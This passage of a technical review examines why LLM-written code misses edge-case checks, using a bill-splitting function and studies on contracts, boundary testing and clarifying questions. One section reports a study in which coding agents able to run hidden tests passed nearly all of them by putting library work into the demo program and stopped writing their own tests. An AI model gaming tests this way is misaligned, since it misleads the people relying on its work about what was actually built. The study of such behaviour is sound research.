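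That fix is easy and worth trying, but one successful rerun is weak evidence of why the first attempt failed. The sentence doesn't mention the examples, and it might have helped just as much if the prompt had contained none. Any change of wording can also alter what a model writes. The researchers had better evidence in other problems, where they added more examples and the model then solved the task. But a new example both makes the old ones less dominant and gives the model new information about what the user wants, so either effect could explain the success.

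The 4.86 percent figure for overlooked edge cases probably understates how often they occur. The problems had an average of only three or seven tests each, depending on the collection, and an omission that no test covers doesn't count as a mistake. When the researchers sorted the same programs by what was wrong with them, missing conditions made up 14.24 percent of the mistakes, though many of these presumably had another cause, such as unclear wording.

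Sometimes a model misses a case that the prompt mentions. One problem asked for the number of vowels in a word and added that "y" counts only at the end of the word. The model got the rule for "y" wrong, then got it right when the researchers moved it earlier in the prompt.

Results from newer models suggest that a general reminder has limited effect. In the Foresight-SWE tests, a much longer instruction to look for unnamed inputs helped two strong models, but they still missed most of the later defects.

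### Models that come close to writing the check

A model might also have some information about where a check belongs and still not write it. Newer models show some hints of this. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned negative ranges as an assumption without changing its code, and agents could usually repair a defect once someone had described it.

Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code*, looked for more direct evidence in the models' internal scores. They used two versions each of DeepSeekCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder, with between 1.3 and 7 billion parameters. These models came out in 2024 and are very small by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages below are weak evidence about current models. Each model wrote code for 230 Java tasks from open-source projects, and the researchers compared it with the code the projects' programmers had written.

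#### An index based on conditions

The comparison uses conditions, the smallest true-or-false tests in a program's branches and loops, such as `n < 1`. Li and colleagues define a relative robustness index (RRI):

RRI = (conditions in both versions + α × conditions only in the generated version) ÷ (conditions in the human version) − 1

The weight for extra conditions, α, is set to 1. The index is negative when the generated code is less robust than the human code and positive when it is more robust.

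Suppose the human version of `split_bill` rejects `n < 1` and `total_cents < 0`, and has no other conditions.

| Conditions in the generated version | RRI |
|---|---|
| none | 0 ÷ 2 − 1 = −1 |
| `n < 1` | 1 ÷ 2 − 1 = −0.5 |
| `n < 1` and `total_cents < 0` | 2 ÷ 2 − 1 = 0 |
| `n > 1000` and `total_cents > 1000000` | (0 + 2) ÷ 2 − 1 = 0 |

The version in the last row has neither of the checks the human programmer thought necessary, yet it gets the same index as a version with both. With α at 1, the index only compares how many conditions the two versions have, so "less robust" in this study means "has fewer conditions".

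On average, 43.1 percent of the generated functions that compiled had a negative index, 42.9 percent had an index of zero and 14.1 percent had a positive one. The human functions had about two conditions each, while the generated ones averaged between 1.39 and 1.78, depending on the model. Java's `try` statement appeared in around 3 percent of the human functions and 1 to 3 percent of the generated ones. So the generated code mainly lacked checks that prevent exceptions, rather than handlers that catch them.

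The researchers then read 400 of the functions with a negative index. Over 90 percent of the faults they found were missing conditions, most often a check for null. This is expected, because these functions were selected for having fewer conditions than the human version. About 70 percent of the faults were in the first line, where programmers usually put guard clauses. That figure is probably a little high, since the researchers recorded only the earliest fault in each function.

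#### How high "if" ranked

An LLM writes code one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word or symbol. At each step it scores every possible next token. Li and colleagues studied 250 places where the generated code lacked a condition that the human-written code had. Their software always chose the highest-scoring token, and in 69 percent of these places "if" scored second or third. They conclude that the models recognise the need for a check but don't always act on it.

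A simpler explanation is that lines of Java very often start with "if", so it may score highly almost everywhere. The researchers' attempts to fix the problem support this.

They call the first of their two repairs RobGen-Adj. It works while the model is writing. Whenever "if" is among the top three tokens, the software raises its score:

new score = old score + Δ × (rank − 1)

Δ is fixed for each of the four models, at a value between 1.63 and 2.29, and is large enough to rank "if" first in most of the 250 places. Suppose "return" scores 12.0, "int" 11.4 and "if" 10.9, and Δ is 2.1. Because "if" ranks third, its score rises by 2Δ, or 4.2, to 15.1. The model then writes "if" and has to complete the condition.

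With this repair, the functions from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 5.40 conditions, up from 1.97, while the human versions averaged 2.03. "If" must often have been in the top three where the human programmer saw no need for a condition, so a high rank is weak evidence that the model has detected a missing case.

The other repair, RobGen-Ins, works on a finished function. If the first line contains no condition, the software inserts `if` below the function's opening line and has the model fill in the text between there and the rest of the code. For `split_bill`, the model might add `if n <= 0: return []`. This would prevent the crash for zero diners, but the caller would get an empty list instead of an error. Both repairs push the model to write a condition and let it choose how to handle the case without asking anyone.

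According to Li and colleagues, RobGen reduces the share of less robust code by 20 percent. But the index counts conditions and the repairs add them, so an improvement was almost certain. A better measure is the share of the human programmers' conditions that also appear in the generated code, which rose by 4 to 9 percentage points. The repairs added some of the right checks, along with many others. Pass@1 rose for some models and fell for others. For example, it rose from 34.4 to 37.4 percent for the smallest DeepSeekCoder with both repairs, and fell from 41.7 to 39.1 percent for StarCoder2-7B, a fifth model, with RobGen-Ins.

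The researchers also tried a prompt that asked for input validation, boundary checks and error handling. It changed the average number of conditions by between −0.07 and +0.32. These small models mostly failed to follow the instruction, which is another reason not to assume the findings hold for current models.

### Tests that leave out invalid inputs

If a benchmark's tests don't include an edge case, a model gains nothing in the score by handling it.

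*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) showed how much HumanEval, a popular set of tests, was missing. HumanEval has 164 Python tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. The researchers built a tool called EvalPlus to add more. ChatGPT read the correct solution to each task and suggested about 30 inputs, and a program then produced many more by making small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. The correct solution provided the expected output for each input. The new version had an average of 764 tests per task.

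When Liu and colleagues added new tests, GPT-4's pass@1 fell from 88.4 to 76.2 percent, and ChatGPT's from 73.2 to 63.4 percent. So about one in seven of the GPT-4 programs that had passed the old tests was wrong. They also found mistakes in 18 of the supposedly correct human solutions, including five that failed on edge cases such as an empty list.

Many of the new inputs were invalid, however. For 83 of the 164 tasks, the researchers wrote preconditions as assertions, such as `assert n > 0`, and EvalPlus discards any input that breaks them. This is reasonable because an invalid input has no agreed result, so it would be unfair to mark a program wrong for responding differently from the reference solution.

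So even EvalPlus, a much stricter benchmark, tests only some kinds of edge case. If the precondition is that n is at least 1, EvalPlus would keep `split_bill(100, 3)`, which could expose the missing cent, but discard the calls with 0 and −2 diners. A version that raises a clear error for −2 would therefore get the same score as one that returns an empty list.

#### When agents can see their test results

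Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (*Building to the Test*, 2026) studied what happens when a coding agent can check its score as it works. They asked GitHub's Copilot agent, using either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library, meaning code that other programs can call. A set of 222 tests checked the table's behaviour through a small demo program. The agents could never read the tests, but in 12 of the 18 runs they could execute them and see which passed.

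In the six runs without access, the agents built real libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In 11 of the 12 runs with access, the agents ran the tests and eventually passed 221 or all 222. But in seven of these runs, the demo did some of the work that belonged in the library. Some of these libraries had their own version of the feature, which the demo never used, and others didn't have the feature. To confirm this, the researchers disabled the unused library code for one feature in a GPT-5.5 run, and all 29 tests for that feature still passed.

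The Claude runs also show a milder effect. Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own in each run without access to the tests, but none in any of its six runs with access, even when the library was sound. Ma and colleagues write that once the tests define when the job is finished, anything they don't score becomes optional.

This experiment is about where agents put their code, not about edge cases, and it covers only two agents and one task. The researchers leave open how common the behaviour is and whether training causes it. The agents missed between 33 and 74 behaviours in the runs without access to the tests, and at most one in the 11 runs where they ran the tests. If the behaviour carries over to edge cases, a team that wants an agent to handle zero diners should probably include a test for zero diners.

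### Which explanations have the best support

The best-supported explanation is that some requests leave the behaviour open. This doesn't depend on any measurement, since a model cannot work out a restaurant's refund policy from a request that doesn't mention refunds. It is much less certain how many missing checks come from gaps like this, because Chen and colleagues' largest category mixes them with ordinary misunderstandings.

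Researchers have also measured how much people leave out of requirements documents, though not out of prompts. It is conjecture that models learn the same habit from human code, and Li and colleagues' results count somewhat against it. The models they tested wrote fewer conditions than human programmers did for the same tasks, so imitation probably doesn't fully explain the omissions, unless the models' training code was written less carefully than the code in the projects studied.

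The evidence on examples is suggestive, but an experiment that changed only the examples would be more convincing. "If" did rank high, but the interpretation of that rank is doubtful.

A leading benchmark left invalid inputs out of its scoring, and some agents neglect what the tests don't cover. It is not known whether this has taught models to omit guard clauses, or whether training rewards code for not crashing.

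## Writing down the behaviour at the limits before generating code

The function's owner can decide in advance how the function should behave in unusual cases that a request would otherwise leave out, and write this down for the model.

### Three levels of explicitness

*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) compares three ways of preparing a request. The first is a plain request that describes the task in a few sentences. The second adds light structure, with headings for the goal, inputs, outputs, constraints, assumptions and acceptance criteria. An acceptance criterion is an example such as "given a bill of 100 cents and two diners, when the function runs, then it returns [50, 50]".

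Someone could fill in all of these headings for `split_bill` and still accept the faulty one-line function. The third level, full behavioural obligations, adds headings that make the problems harder to miss.

| Heading | Meaning | Entry for `split_bill` |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Something that holds in every valid run | The shares add up to the total |
| Negative requirement | Something the function must never do | Return a list for an impossible headcount |
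| Edge cases | Boundary and exceptional situations | A bill of 0 cents, one diner, fewer cents than diners |
| Tie-breaking rule | How to choose between acceptable results | The first shares take the spare cents |

### A contract for `split_bill`

With these decisions made, the contract is short:

- **Preconditions:** `total_cents` and `n` are whole numbers, `total_cents` is at least 0, and `n` is at least 1.
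- **Postconditions:** the result is a list of `n` shares in whole cents. They add up to `total_cents`, no two differ by more than one cent, and the larger shares come first.
- **If a precondition is broken:** the function raises a ValueError.

Some of these choices could have been different. This contract rejects refunds, so a restaurant that needs them would have to change it or write a second function. Passing the text "100" now raises a ValueError instead of Python's usual TypeError, so a caller needs only one handler for bad input. The spare cents go to whoever comes first in the list, and the calling code can choose the order.

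The contract allows exactly one result for each valid input. If whole-number shares differ by at most one cent, then k of them equal q + 1 and the other n − k equal q, for some k smaller than n. Together they make

total_cents = n × q + k

so q is the total divided by n and rounded down, and k is the remainder. For 100 cents and three diners, q is 33 and k is 1, and the result is [34, 33, 33]. Two cents between three diners gives [1, 1, 0].

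A contract doesn't need special notation. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, point out that ordinary Python functions will do, as long as they return true or false:

```python
def pre(total_cents, n):
    return (type(total_cents) is int and type(n) is int
            and total_cents >= 0 and n >= 1)

def post(shares, total_cents, n):
    return (len(shares) == n
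            and all(type(s) is int for s in shares)
            and sum(shares) == total_cents
            and max(shares) - min(shares) <= 1
            and shares == sorted(shares, reverse=True))
```

The second line of `post` is easy to forget. Without it, `post` would accept [33.5, 33.5, 33] for three diners, because those shares add to 100 and differ by only half a cent. Prasetya and colleagues call a postcondition "full" if it accepts every correct result and rejects every wrong one, and "partial" if it accepts some wrong results.

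Contracts can contain mistakes too, so they are worth testing on a few cases. The benchmark *VerusEval* (2026) uses three kinds of cases to test contracts written for Verus, a tool that proves Rust programs correct.

| Kind of case | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pair | (100, 3) with [34, 33, 33] | Accept the input and the result |
| Wrong-output pair | (100, 3) with [33, 33, 33] | Accept the input, reject the result |
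| Invalid input | (100, 0) | Reject the input |

For a wrong-output pair, the contract has to accept the input. Otherwise, someone could avoid the missing cent by adding a precondition that the total must divide evenly by n, which would exclude many restaurant bills.

### An experiment with 72 participants

Onagh and Nayebi tested whether more explicit requests lead to better code. Their 72 participants had all taken a course on writing software requirements within the previous five years. Each worked on one of two Python tasks, either suggesting meeting times or checking whether limited resources could satisfy a list of requests. The task descriptions were deliberately incomplete. For example, meetings had to respect "typical working hours", but the hours weren't given.

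Twenty-four people worked at each level of explicitness, half of them on each task. Those with plain requests could start prompting right away, while the others first had to fill in the template for their level. Everyone used the free version of ChatGPT-4o, wrote at least five tests and confirmed that their code passed them. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each submission. The percentages below show what share of the hidden tests of each kind failed.

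| | Plain request | Light structure | Full obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of failed tests | 21.54 | 19.67 | 11.38 |
| Invariants | 92.7% | 85.4% | 31.5% |
| Constraints | 76.5% | 71.1% | 51.4% |
| Unsupported assumptions | 58.3% | 49.5% | 23.6% |
| Edge cases | 48.2% | 47.9% | 31.0% |
| Tie-breaking | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Submissions that passed every test | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Light structure reduced failures by only 8.7 percent compared with plain requests, while full obligations reduced them by 47.2 percent. Edge-case failures fell by about a third and invariant failures by about two thirds. Invariant failures may have fallen further because an invariant such as "the shares add up to the total" applies to every valid input, including those nobody thought of, while a list of edge cases covers only the cases listed.

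Even with full obligations, the average submission failed a third of the tests. Some of these failures may not have been mistakes, because Onagh and Nayebi based the tests partly on "plausible domain rules". A participant who wrote down sensible working hours could still fail if the researchers had different hours in mind. In a real project, the person filling in the template may know the intended rules or can ask the owner, so the benefit could be larger than in this study.

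The statistical support is mixed. A simple comparison of the three groups shows a very clear difference (p < 0.001). A second model, which adjusts for the task, estimates that full obligations cut failures to 0.48 times the level for plain requests (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.93). Its p-value rises from 0.029 to 0.205 after correction for multiple comparisons, well above the usual 0.05 threshold. Full obligations therefore probably helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

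Adjusting for Python skill, experience with LLMs, and the number and length of prompts barely changed the results. But the participants with templates also had to think about the task before prompting, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from that thinking and how much from the text. The participants also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and none of them used a coding agent.

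Writing a contract is of little use if it is left out of the prompt. Participants with the full template mentioned only 60 percent of their entries in their prompts, and those with the light template 45 percent. In these two groups, people who reused more of their entries averaged 14.06 failed tests, compared with 19.46 for the rest, though this difference was not significant after adjustment. Pasting the whole contract into the prompt avoids leaving entries out.

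#### Which entries helped most

Onagh and Nayebi also calculated an odds ratio for each kind of entry. The odds of passing are the number of passed tests divided by the number of failed ones, and the ratio compares these odds for specifications with and without the entry.

| Entry in the specification | Odds ratio for passing a hidden test |
|---|---|
| Functional requirements | 2.80 |
| Invariants | 2.62 |
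| Negative requirements | 2.62 |
| Tie-breaking rules | 1.99 |
| Exception handling | 1.48 |
| Constraints | 1.36 (not significant) |
| Acceptance criteria | 0.37 |

These ratios may largely reflect which template people had, so they don't show that invariants matter more than exception handling. The average submission with full obligations passed 21.62 tests and failed 11.38, while the average one with light structure passed 13.33 and failed 19.67. The odds of passing a test were therefore 2.80 times as high with full obligations. This is exactly the ratio for functional requirements, which had a heading only in the full template.

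The same explanation fits the acceptance criteria. Onagh and Nayebi suggest that their ratio is low because the criteria appear more often in harder specifications. A simpler reason is that only the light template had a heading for them, and the group using it did worse. Onagh and Nayebi calculated no ratio for edge cases, so the experiment can't show which single heading a busy developer should fill in.

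#### After a change in the requirements

The participants then revised their code to meet a new requirement, either that Friday meetings start no later than 15:00 or that at least one resource stay free. The revision broke at least one previously passing test in eight of the 72 submissions. Two of the eight were from plain requests, two from light structure and four from full obligations.

Onagh and Nayebi conclude that explicit obligations made regressions "shallower", meaning that each affected submission lost less working behaviour. Their averages imply that the two affected submissions with plain requests lost 2 tests in total, the two with light structure lost 9, and the four with full obligations lost 4. The loss per affected submission was therefore about one test with both plain requests and full obligations. Full obligations look better only when compared with light structure, and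 that difference comes entirely from two people's code.

#### How participants judged their own code

Before seeing any results, participants predicted their code's pass rate on the hidden tests. Those with plain requests overestimated it by 22.8 percentage points, those with light structure overestimated it by 5.7 points, and those with full obligations underestimated it by 22.2 points. After the new requirement, the plain group still overestimated by 22.7 points, while the light-structure and full-obligations groups underestimated by 17.4 and 18.2 points.

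Onagh and Nayebi describe this as better calibration, but with full obligations, people underestimated the code about as much as they overestimated it with plain requests. Underestimating is probably the safer mistake, because it may lead a developer to spend an unnecessary hour checking the code rather than release a function that loses money. A written list of obligations also gives a doubtful developer something specific to check.

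### Whether generated code follows a stated contract

Liu and colleagues noted that the preconditions they wrote for EvalPlus could also go into the prompt to clarify the request. *ContractEval* (Lim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 364 Python tasks, tried this and then tested the generated code on the kind of input that EvalPlus discards.

To produce invalid inputs, an LLM translates each precondition into a logical formula. A solver, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, then looks for inputs that break one or more of the conditions and meet the rest. With the two conditions `total_cents >= 0` and `n >= 1`, it can look for a bad total, a bad headcount, or both. Lim and colleagues kept an input only if the reference solution ran normally on it with its checks removed, so their benchmark concentrates on silent failures. If the one-line `split_bill`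 were the reference, they would keep (100, -2), which returns an empty list, and drop (100, 0), which crashes with or without a check.

They tested five small open models with three kinds of prompt. The table gives the range across the models.

| Prompt | pass@1 on valid inputs | Invalid inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 75–82% | 0% |
| Task and contract | 71–75% | 23–41% |
| Task, contract and examples of invalid calls | 70–73% | 49–53% |

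The zero in the first row may overstate the failure, because Lim and colleagues count an input as rejected only if the function raises an AssertionError, the exception Python raises when an assertion fails. An ordinary request doesn't mention assertions, and a function that raised a ValueError for bad input would apparently have scored no better than one that accepted it. The other two rows are more informative because the prompt stated the conditions and the code still accepted about half of the invalid inputs or more.

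One task was to remove the first and last occurrence of a character from a text. The contract required the text to be a non-empty string and the character to be a string of length one. One model checked both lengths but not the types. When the prompt also included the call `remove_Occ(2.0, 3.0)` and the error it should raise, the model added the type checks. It therefore makes sense to include a few invalid calls in the request, such as `split_bill(100, 0)` and `split_bill("100", 3)`, along with the error each should raise.

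Stating the contract also lowered pass@1 for every model. Some of the added checks may have rejected valid inputs, though Lim and colleagues don't establish the cause. Pass@1 was 1.8 points higher on average when the model wrote the function first and added the contract checks in a second step than when it was given everything at once, but for most models the code then rejected fewer invalid inputs. Larger and newer models may follow contracts more closely, but these results are a good reason to run the invalid calls instead of assuming that the code enforces the contract.

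### Letting the model write the contract

A model could also draft the contract, but it may leave out the same cases that it would leave out of the code.

Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, had GPT-5, GPT-4o and an open model write contracts for 164 short Python problems. They checked the contracts with CrossHair, which searches for inputs that make an assertion fail. When the prompt asked only for a postcondition, 76 to 82 percent of the contracts admitted invalid inputs. When it also asked for preconditions, 10 to 12 percent did. Much of this improvement is unsurprising, since the first prompt hadn't asked for preconditions, but adding the request takes only one sentence.

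In one problem, a function takes a number that must be greater than 1 and not prime, and returns its largest prime factor. A model asked only for a postcondition wrote one that requires the result to be prime and to divide the number. The postcondition omits the limits on the input, so CrossHair reported a fault in correct code for the input 1. It also doesn't require the factor to be the largest, so for 12 it would accept 2 as well as 3.

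Ordinary tests don't reveal missing preconditions. The benchmark's tests use valid inputs, and 86.6 percent of GPT-5's postcondition-only contracts passed them. Only 13.0 percent passed when CrossHair could try other inputs, compared with 81.1 percent when the contracts included preconditions.

Preconditions can also be off by one. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a function that removes the entry at position `k` from a list. Positions start at 0, so the correct upper bound is `k < length`. Requiring `k < length - 1` excludes the last entry, while `k < length + 1` allows a position just past the end. The equivalent mistakes for `split_bill` are `n > 1`, which excludes a single diner, and `n >= 0`, which allows a party of zero.

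All ten general-purpose models that Ye and colleagues tested wrote preconditions that admitted an invalid input more often than preconditions that excluded a valid one. The rates were 9.6 and 1.6 percent for OpenAI's o3, and 3.3 and 1.7 percent for Claude Opus 4. A reviewer of a model's contract should therefore look first for invalid inputs that the contract admits.

The best model overall, o3, wrote a fully correct contract for 52.3 percent of the 189 tasks. The contracts had to be in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs, and 23.1 percent of o3's postconditions weren't valid Lean code. Its score might well have been higher in Python.

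Prasetya and colleagues tested 24 models on 40 Python tasks, and none wrote correct conditions for all of them. The models did better on preconditions than on postconditions, but the comparison is uneven because only 19 tasks had preconditions, 17 of them fairly simple, while 28 of the 40 postconditions needed nested conditions, loops or recursion. Partial postconditions are a particular problem in code from real projects. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), which has 420 tasks from 121 open-source projects, reports that models are substantially better at writing conditions that correct code satisfies than at writing conditions that also expose defective code.

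#### Training models to write contracts

In *Better Specifications, Better Code*, Gidey, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve contracts by fine-tuning (further training) an existing model on 2,056 examples, each pairing a programming task with a contract. The fine-tuned model writes a contract, checks it against the task and tries to repair any faults. The original model then writes the code, with the contract in its prompt.

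Without a contract, the five open models tested solved between 14.6 and 19.7 percent of 1,007 contest problems. Contracts from the original models, before fine-tuning, added between 0.1 and 1.0 percentage points. With fine-tuning, checking and repair, the total gain was between 1.5 and 3.3 points. Contest problems normally guarantee valid inputs, so rejecting invalid ones would not raise these scores. The method could be more useful for functions that can receive invalid inputs.

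The contracts were often wrong. Two of the researchers read each model's 1,007 final contracts and judged 176 to 426 of them correct, depending on the model. Programs written from correct contracts passed more often, but easy problems probably lead to both good contracts and good code, so the higher pass rate doesn't show how much the contracts contributed.

The automatic check was also unreliable. For the strongest model, the researchers found 481 contracts that needed repair, and the check caught 296 of them. It also flagged 211 of the 526 that needed no repair. For each of the five models, checking and repair turned 6 to 32 failed programs into successes and 2 to 21 successes into failures.

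A contract written by a model is therefore best treated as a draft. It can include a precondition that the owner forgot, and correcting it may be quicker than writing one from scratch. But a second pass by the same model is a weak check, and some clauses depend on facts that are in neither the request nor the code, such as the restaurant's refund policy.

### The cost of a full contract

Writing a complete contract can take as much work as writing the function. The contract for `split_bill` is much longer than the one-line body it corrects. In VERINA, the typical task has 4 lines of specification and 9 lines of code, but the longest specification has 62 lines and the longest program has 38. Prasetya and colleagues think this effort is the most likely reason companies rarely ask developers for formal contracts.

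*Contract Programming*, a chapter in a tutorial on the D programming language, considers the same objection for a short function. It answers that nobody writes bugs on purpose, and that functions with explicit expectations are more likely to stay correct as people change them. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

Comparing the contract and the function by line count also makes less sense now that a model can write the function in seconds. Most of the owner's effort goes into deciding who pays the odd cent and whether refunds are allowed. Skipping the contract saves that effort but leaves the decisions to the model or to Python's rules for division. The finished contract can also serve as a test oracle.

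Not every function needs a full contract. For a script that one person will run once and check by eye, a plain request is enough. For code that handles money, deletes data or accepts input from strangers, the owner should at least write down what counts as valid input, what must always be true of the result, and which error to raise. This takes a few lines and would have exposed every wrong result from the one-line `split_bill`.

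Even the full contract above sets no upper limit on `n`, so a call with a billion diners is valid.

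## Getting a list of cases and questions from the model

A model can suggest cases that a contract leaves out, such as a bill for a billion diners, before or while it writes the code. One approach is to have it list cases for each category of input. Another is to have it ask the function's owner which meaning is intended when a request could reasonably mean two things. Simply telling a model to consider edge cases is quicker, but in the Foresight-SWE tests it helped some models and hurt another.

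### Listing cases by category

Testers used this approach long before LLMs existed. It combines two techniques, both of which *Boundary Value Test Input Generation Using Prompt Engineering with LLMs* (Guo, Li and Tsuchiya, 2025) describes. Equivalence partitioning divides the possible inputs into classes that a program should treat alike, so that one example from a class can represent the rest. Boundary value analysis picks values at the edges of those classes, where programmers often make mistakes such as off-by-one errors.

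A person or a model can apply them in six steps:

1. List everything the result depends on. For `split_bill`, this is the total and the headcount. If the function belongs to an object, the object's internal state also counts, as *Evaluating Large Language Models for the Generation of Unit Tests* (2025) points out.
2. Divide each of these into classes, including wrong types. The classes don't have to be ranges. In *LLM Based Input Space Partitioning Testing for Library APIs* (2025), a model divides complex numbers into ordinary non-negative numbers and all others.
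3. Take the values at and next to each boundary.
4. Combine the values of different inputs.
5. Add failures of the surroundings, such as a missing file or a dropped connection.
6. Work out what the code does in each case, strike out duplicates and impossible cases, and write down any question that remains.

For `split_bill`, the values around the boundaries are −1, 0 and 1 for the total and −1, 0, 1 and 2 for the headcount, which makes twelve calls. The three calls with zero diners all give the same error and raise the same question, and the three with −1 diners all return an empty list, so one call from each group is enough. The three calls with a single diner add no new question, so they are dropped. That leaves five calls, and the table adds three more for a huge party and for numbers of the wrong type.

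| Call | Current result | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| `split_bill(1, 2)` | [0, 0] | Who pays the odd cent? |
| `split_bill(0, 2)` | [0, 0] | Can the payment system handle a charge of zero? |
| `split_bill(-1, 2)` | [-1, -1] | Are refunds allowed? |
| `split_bill(1, 0)` | ZeroDivisionError | Which error should the caller get? |
| `split_bill(1, -1)` | [] | Should this raise the same error as zero diners? |
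| `split_bill(100, 1000000000)` | A billion zeros, if they fit in memory | What is the largest party? |
| `split_bill(19.99, 2)` | [9.0, 9.0] | Should the function reject a total in dollars? |
| `split_bill(100, 2.0)` | TypeError | Does 2.0 count as a whole number of diners? |

A model will probably also suggest some impossible cases, such as a remainder when one person pays a whole number of cents, a total that overflows in Python, or a missing file when the function reads no files. The card terminal could lose its connection after the first diner has paid, but that case belongs on the list for `charge_table`.

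The contract already covers six of the eight questions, but not the ones about the largest party and the charge of zero. The question about a zero charge matters more than it seems, because the contract splits one cent between two people as [1, 0], which charges one person nothing. So the list is useful even to someone who has written a careful contract.

The number of input combinations grows quickly. A function with twelve inputs and three possible values for each has 531,441 combinations, so a tester has to choose which ones to test.

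### What models leave off their lists

Guo and colleagues tested whether naming boundary value testing in a prompt helps. They gave GPT-4o the code of eight small C and C++ programs and asked for either "boundary value test inputs" or "test inputs". They either asked for 50 inputs or let the model choose how many to write, and ran each prompt three times. They also made at least 18 faulty copies of each program. They counted a fault as found if some input made the faulty copy take a different path through its branches than the original.

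The table gives the average share of faults found, calculated from their results for the eight programs.

| Inputs | Model chooses the number | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary values requested | 70% | 78% |
| No particular kind requested | 68% | 82% |
| Random | not tested | 48% |

GPT-4o's inputs were much better than random ones, but asking for boundary values made little difference. When the model chose the number of inputs, the boundary prompt did better on only three of the eight programs. Guo and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o included some boundary values without being asked and didn't analyse the boundaries fully when asked. They conclude that more inputs don't reliably find more faults, although 50 inputs did find more on average.

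The model did worst on an aircraft collision program with twelve inputs. Its 50 boundary inputs found 18 to 43 percent of the faults, depending on the run, while random inputs found 29 percent. Combining inputs is apparently harder for a model than picking values for each one.

Each prompt was a single sentence that didn't ask for classes or combinations, so this experiment doesn't test the full method. The model also worked from the code, which doesn't show that a check is missing. The one-line `split_bill` has no branches, so every call that returns a result takes the same path, and this way of scoring would never detect the missing cent.

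*Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) starts from the written specification instead. Its method, TRAILS, judges whether a program is correct. A model describes three scenarios for the program's behaviour, with any preconditions, and writes inputs for each. TRAILS runs the program on these inputs, and the model, without seeing the code, then checks each input and output against the specification. In its best-performing setting, TRAILS accepts a program if the model approves about 80 percent of the outputs.

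The TRAILS paper compares its method with asking the same models to reason about the code, using two sets of contest problems and three mid-sized open models. The score is the correlation between verdicts and the truth, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. TRAILS scored higher in all six comparisons, by about 0.05 to 0.14, and used 12 to 22 times as many tokens. TRAILS also runs the code, so these results don't show how much the scenarios contributed.

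TRAILS wrongly accepted one program that called itself endlessly whenever its first number was larger than its second. The model had listed that scenario, but TRAILS discards every input that crashes the program because it can't determine whether the input or the code is to blame. It therefore tested the program only on inputs that worked. The same rule would discard `split_bill(100, 0)`.

Another faulty program was supposed to examine every stretch of letters in a text, but examined only those that began at the first letter. The models' scenarios were mostly about the length of the text and the size of the program's other input, a divisor. Few included a stretch that began after the first letter, but when one did, the models usually spotted the error.

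TRAILS also treats two inputs in the same scenario as duplicates if they run the same lines of code. For the one-line `split_bill`, this could remove (100, 3) and keep (100, 2), which would hide the missing cent. It is safer to remove a case only if it leads to the same question as another.

### Clarifying questions

A clarifying question is worth asking when plausible readings of a request lead to different behaviour. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) checks for this automatically. It has a model write several programs for the same request, runs them on the same inputs and groups them by matching outputs. If all the outputs agree, it asks nothing. If they differ, it shows the model one program from each group and has it work out what in the request caused the difference. The model then writes questions, and the system adds the answers to the request.

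For the request "sort a list of elements", some programs sorted in ascending order and others in descending order, so ClarifyGPT asked which was wanted. An earlier tool, GPT-Engineer, asked five questions about the same request. One was about the preferred programming language, although the request already included a line of Python.

Mu and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4 on 427 short Python problems. It flagged 140 of them and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people answered the questions, and pass@1 rose from 70.96 to 80.80 percent. But the participants could see the problems' tests, including the expected outputs, while they answered. The gain was therefore measured with people who already knew the right results, and a person answering questions about edge cases often doesn't know them.

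The check also misses any assumption that all the programs share, because their outputs agree and no question follows. For example, when Trail of Bits asked three models to translate a function, all three produced the same code, and none of their responses raised the question of the largest number. Likewise, if a model always writes the one-line `split_bill`, the check would never produce a question about the odd cent.

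#### Starting from the question

Models generate too few clarifying questions on their own. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming problems and recorded the question that would recover each detail. Problems required 1.65 questions on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 0.29 and GPT-5 generated 0.70. When two details were missing, the best of the six models generated questions about both only 8 percent of the time.

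Some of the deletions may not have left a real gap. In one example, a program removes cards from a stack, and the researchers deleted the statement that the stack is never empty. The model's program started with an empty stack and crashed. But the request still said that the stack starts with 100 cards and that there are at most 100 steps, so the model didn't need to ask a question. It had misread the request.

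*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a method from the same group, starts with questions and uses programs to filter them. A model proposes many questions, each with two plausible answers. It drops questions unrelated to the program's required behaviour and those the request already answers. For the latter, it must quote the relevant text. For each remaining question, it writes three programs per answer and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs for an answer agree on it, so that a bug in one program doesn't lead to a needless question. CONTRA keeps the question if the two answers give different outputs for at least one input.

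For `split_bill`, one question might be whether the first or the last diner pays the extra cent. On (100, 3), the two groups of programs would return [34, 33, 33] and [33, 33, 34], so CONTRA would keep the question. It would drop a question about whether the function should use a loop, because the answer would not change any output.

The filter may be too strict for invalid inputs, because the shared inputs have to be valid under both answers. For example, whether refunds are allowed matters only for negative totals, which are invalid if refunds are not allowed. Someone applying the test by hand should count returning a result and raising an error as different behaviour.

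The table gives averages for four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the problems from ClarifyCodeBench plus 80 complete ones, with at most five questions per problem.

| Method | Questions that matched a missing detail | Missing details asked about |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides whether to ask | 42% | 19% |
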